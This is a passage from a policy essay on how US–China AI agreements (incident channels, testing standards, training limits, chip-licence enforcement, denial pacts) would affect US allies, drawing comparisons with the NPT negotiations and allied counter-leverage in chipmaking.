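The incident channel places no obligations on other countries, but an ally could still suffer if Washington told Beijing about a danger first. If the weakness in Fable had been serious and officials had reported it through the channel, Beijing would have learned of a flaw in a model that European banks were using, while the banks had no explanation for the shutdown. Washington would have good reason not to give a rival such information, but allies could still reasonably ask to be warned at the same time as Beijing. They cannot debate each urgent message, so they would need to raise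 this when the two governments write the channel's rules.

A testing standard would apply first to the American and Chinese companies that build the strongest models, whereas the NPT's inspections applied to the countries without nuclear weapons. Allies might therefore welcome a standard, particularly if they could see the test results. They would like it less if developers had to pass the tests before selling models or buying chips, because small European companies would then have to follow rules that suited their largest competitors.

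Anthropic is already drafting one possible piece of such a standard with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It is a scale for judging how dangerous it is when someone gets around a model's safeguards. Ratings depend on how much the technique adds to existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could use it and how hard it is to discover. Anthropic hopes that the scale and its work with the US government might offer a template for global coordination. If Washington took the scale to Beijing, American companies would have shaped it before most allied governments had a say. But governments usually need a published text to apply a technical standard, and publication would give allies time to object.

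A limit on training could be fair or very unequal, depending on how the negotiators wrote it. Suppose the largest American training run so far used 100 units of computing power, the largest Chinese run 80 and the largest European run 20. Under a common ceiling of 100, European developers could still make their runs five times larger. If the agreement froze each country at its present level, they would stay at 20 while the Americans kept 100. The NPT, with its cut-off date of 1967, was closer to a freeze. Allies would probably accept the common ceiling much more readily, especially if they believed larger models were dangerous.

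Washington could enforce such a limit through chip licences. Under the November rule, a data centre's access to chips can already depend on whom it serves, and officials could make it depend on the size of the models the centre trains as well. Beijing would have to impose the same condition on Chinese chips, or countries that Washington refused would turn to Chinese suppliers. The timing that mattered most to an ally would be before the two governments settled the size limit. An ally that first saw the limit afterwards would be in much the same position as Brandt when he received Article I in December 1966.

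A pact to deny frontier systems to third states fits Kiesinger's charge best, because it would restrict only other countries while the two powers kept the systems for themselves. Few allies would object to keeping dangerous models from terrorists, which Bessent has named as a concern, but allies would object strongly if the pact treated France or Japan as a risk too.

Washington can already withhold American models by itself, as it did in June. During that suspension, a European company could still have used a Chinese model, though perhaps a weaker one. A pact in which Beijing agreed to withhold its best models too would remove that alternative. Beijing would also have to stop Chinese developers from publishing those models' weights (the numbers that make up a trained system), because anyone who has downloaded them can keep using them.

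A pact that broad seems unlikely at present. BIS says the United States wants the world to adopt its technology, and the November rule repealed an earlier control on the export of model weights. A temporary restriction is easier to imagine, such as a joint delay in releasing models that are unusually good at hacking. Allies might tolerate a short delay if trusted countries were exempt, but they have little reason to expect an exemption, since the June order exempted no one.

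### Where the nuclear comparison weakens

West Germany could give up a share in nuclear weapons without disrupting daily life. AI models have hundreds of millions of users, many of whom need them for ordinary work, so a cut-off would hurt an ally sooner and affect more people. American companies would also lose customers and would complain to Washington. A long suspension may therefore be harder to sustain than a short one. The closest nuclear parallel is enriched uranium, which American officials were also reluctant to withhold.

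Private ownership of the models makes the effects of an order less predictable. In June the government barred foreigners, but Anthropic could not tell which users were foreign, so Americans lost access too. The company also criticised the order in public within hours. No company could have done the same over American warheads in Germany. But private ownership does not make access secure, because an export control would override a contract between a European government and an American developer. Röttger's plan would protect Europe only if Washington also promised to respect the contracts, or feared European retaliation too much to override them.

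Dangerous AI abilities may also spread much faster than the ability to make nuclear weapons. If Anthropic's tests were accurate, officials withdrew Fable over an ability that a Chinese model already had. A ban on a particular ability might therefore be pointless within months, and the superpowers would have to keep revising it. Each revision would give allies another chance to object, a chance Bonn did not have once the NPT's first two articles were settled. But an ally that gets last year's abilities cheaply can still depend on Washington for this year's. The gap between the two matters most in cyber-defence, where attackers may have the newer model.

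Allies also supply things that the United States and China need. The Dutch company ASML makes advanced machines for printing chips, South Korea produces high-bandwidth memory and Japanese companies make much of the other chipmaking equipment. Bonn had no comparable leverage over the superpowers' nuclear programmes. If Washington and Beijing wanted to limit the supply of chips worldwide, they would probably have to ask the Netherlands, South Korea and Japan for help, and each could demand changes in return.

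This counter-leverage has limits. Dada warns that new technology could make any one country's advantage redundant. If the Netherlands held back machines, chip production would suffer only over months or years, while an order like the one in June takes effect the same day. Fewer chips would also hurt the Netherlands. And American law covers some foreign-made products that rely on American technology. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the November rule kept the worldwide scope of this power for advanced computing products.

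The comparison is weakest on the agreements, because Washington and Beijing have not accepted any limit on AI. In November 2026 the United States was still recruiting third countries to help keep computing power from China, which is nearly the opposite of working with China to deny it to those countries. Allies have better evidence that Washington will act alone in using their dependence as leverage than that it will do so with Beijing.

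### Proposals for consulting allies

Most of the published proposals are for secure access to American models and do not deal directly with US–China talks. Reiners (2026) argues in *Washington Could Defuse Europe's "Kill Switch" Fears* that American policy could ease the fear of another shutoff. If Washington accepted the European Commission's demand for equal treatment of partners, that would rule out another order that treated allies and adversaries alike.

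Dada wants the "AI middle powers" to negotiate together, combining Dutch machines, Korean memory, Japanese equipment and British expertise in AI security. She also suggests that Europe attract American data centres in return for firm guarantees of access to AI models. Trump has said he will not let American companies build data centres abroad, which would prevent this exchange if he acted on it. Dada proposes the coalition to secure access to the models, but it would also give allies more power to insist on consultation over US–China agreements. Washington would still have to decide when to show them a text.

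The procedure for the November rule is a poor model for an agreement with China. BIS issued the rule without prior notice (Johnson 2026, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*) and is accepting comments until 19 January 2027, two months after it took effect. Late objections can still work against a purely American rule. In January 2025 the Biden administration published the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have required licences for advanced chips across the world. Industry and allied governments protested, and in May the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. Washington could do this alone, but to change an agreement with China it would have to reopen negotiations with Beijing.

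The fate of the AI Diffusion Rule also supports the main objection to consultation, that allies may use it to block a policy. They might do so for commercial reasons even when the danger is real. Talks with many governments would take longer and leak more easily, and companies that learned of a coming restriction could buy chips before it began. Rusk had similar worries about showing Article I to Bonn. With AI, delay could do more harm, because a model may spread while governments are still discussing how to contain it.

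This objection is strong for emergencies and weaker for standing rules. Washington cannot consult thirty governments before reporting an out-of-control AI agent, but it can consult them in advance about what the channel should carry. A limit on training would take months to negotiate anyway, and would be hard to enforce without the countries that make the equipment.

Washington could save time by consulting only those countries, and perhaps Britain for its testing expertise. But this would favour allies with bargaining power. Singapore and Malaysia, which the November rule hit hardest, would learn the terms from the press.
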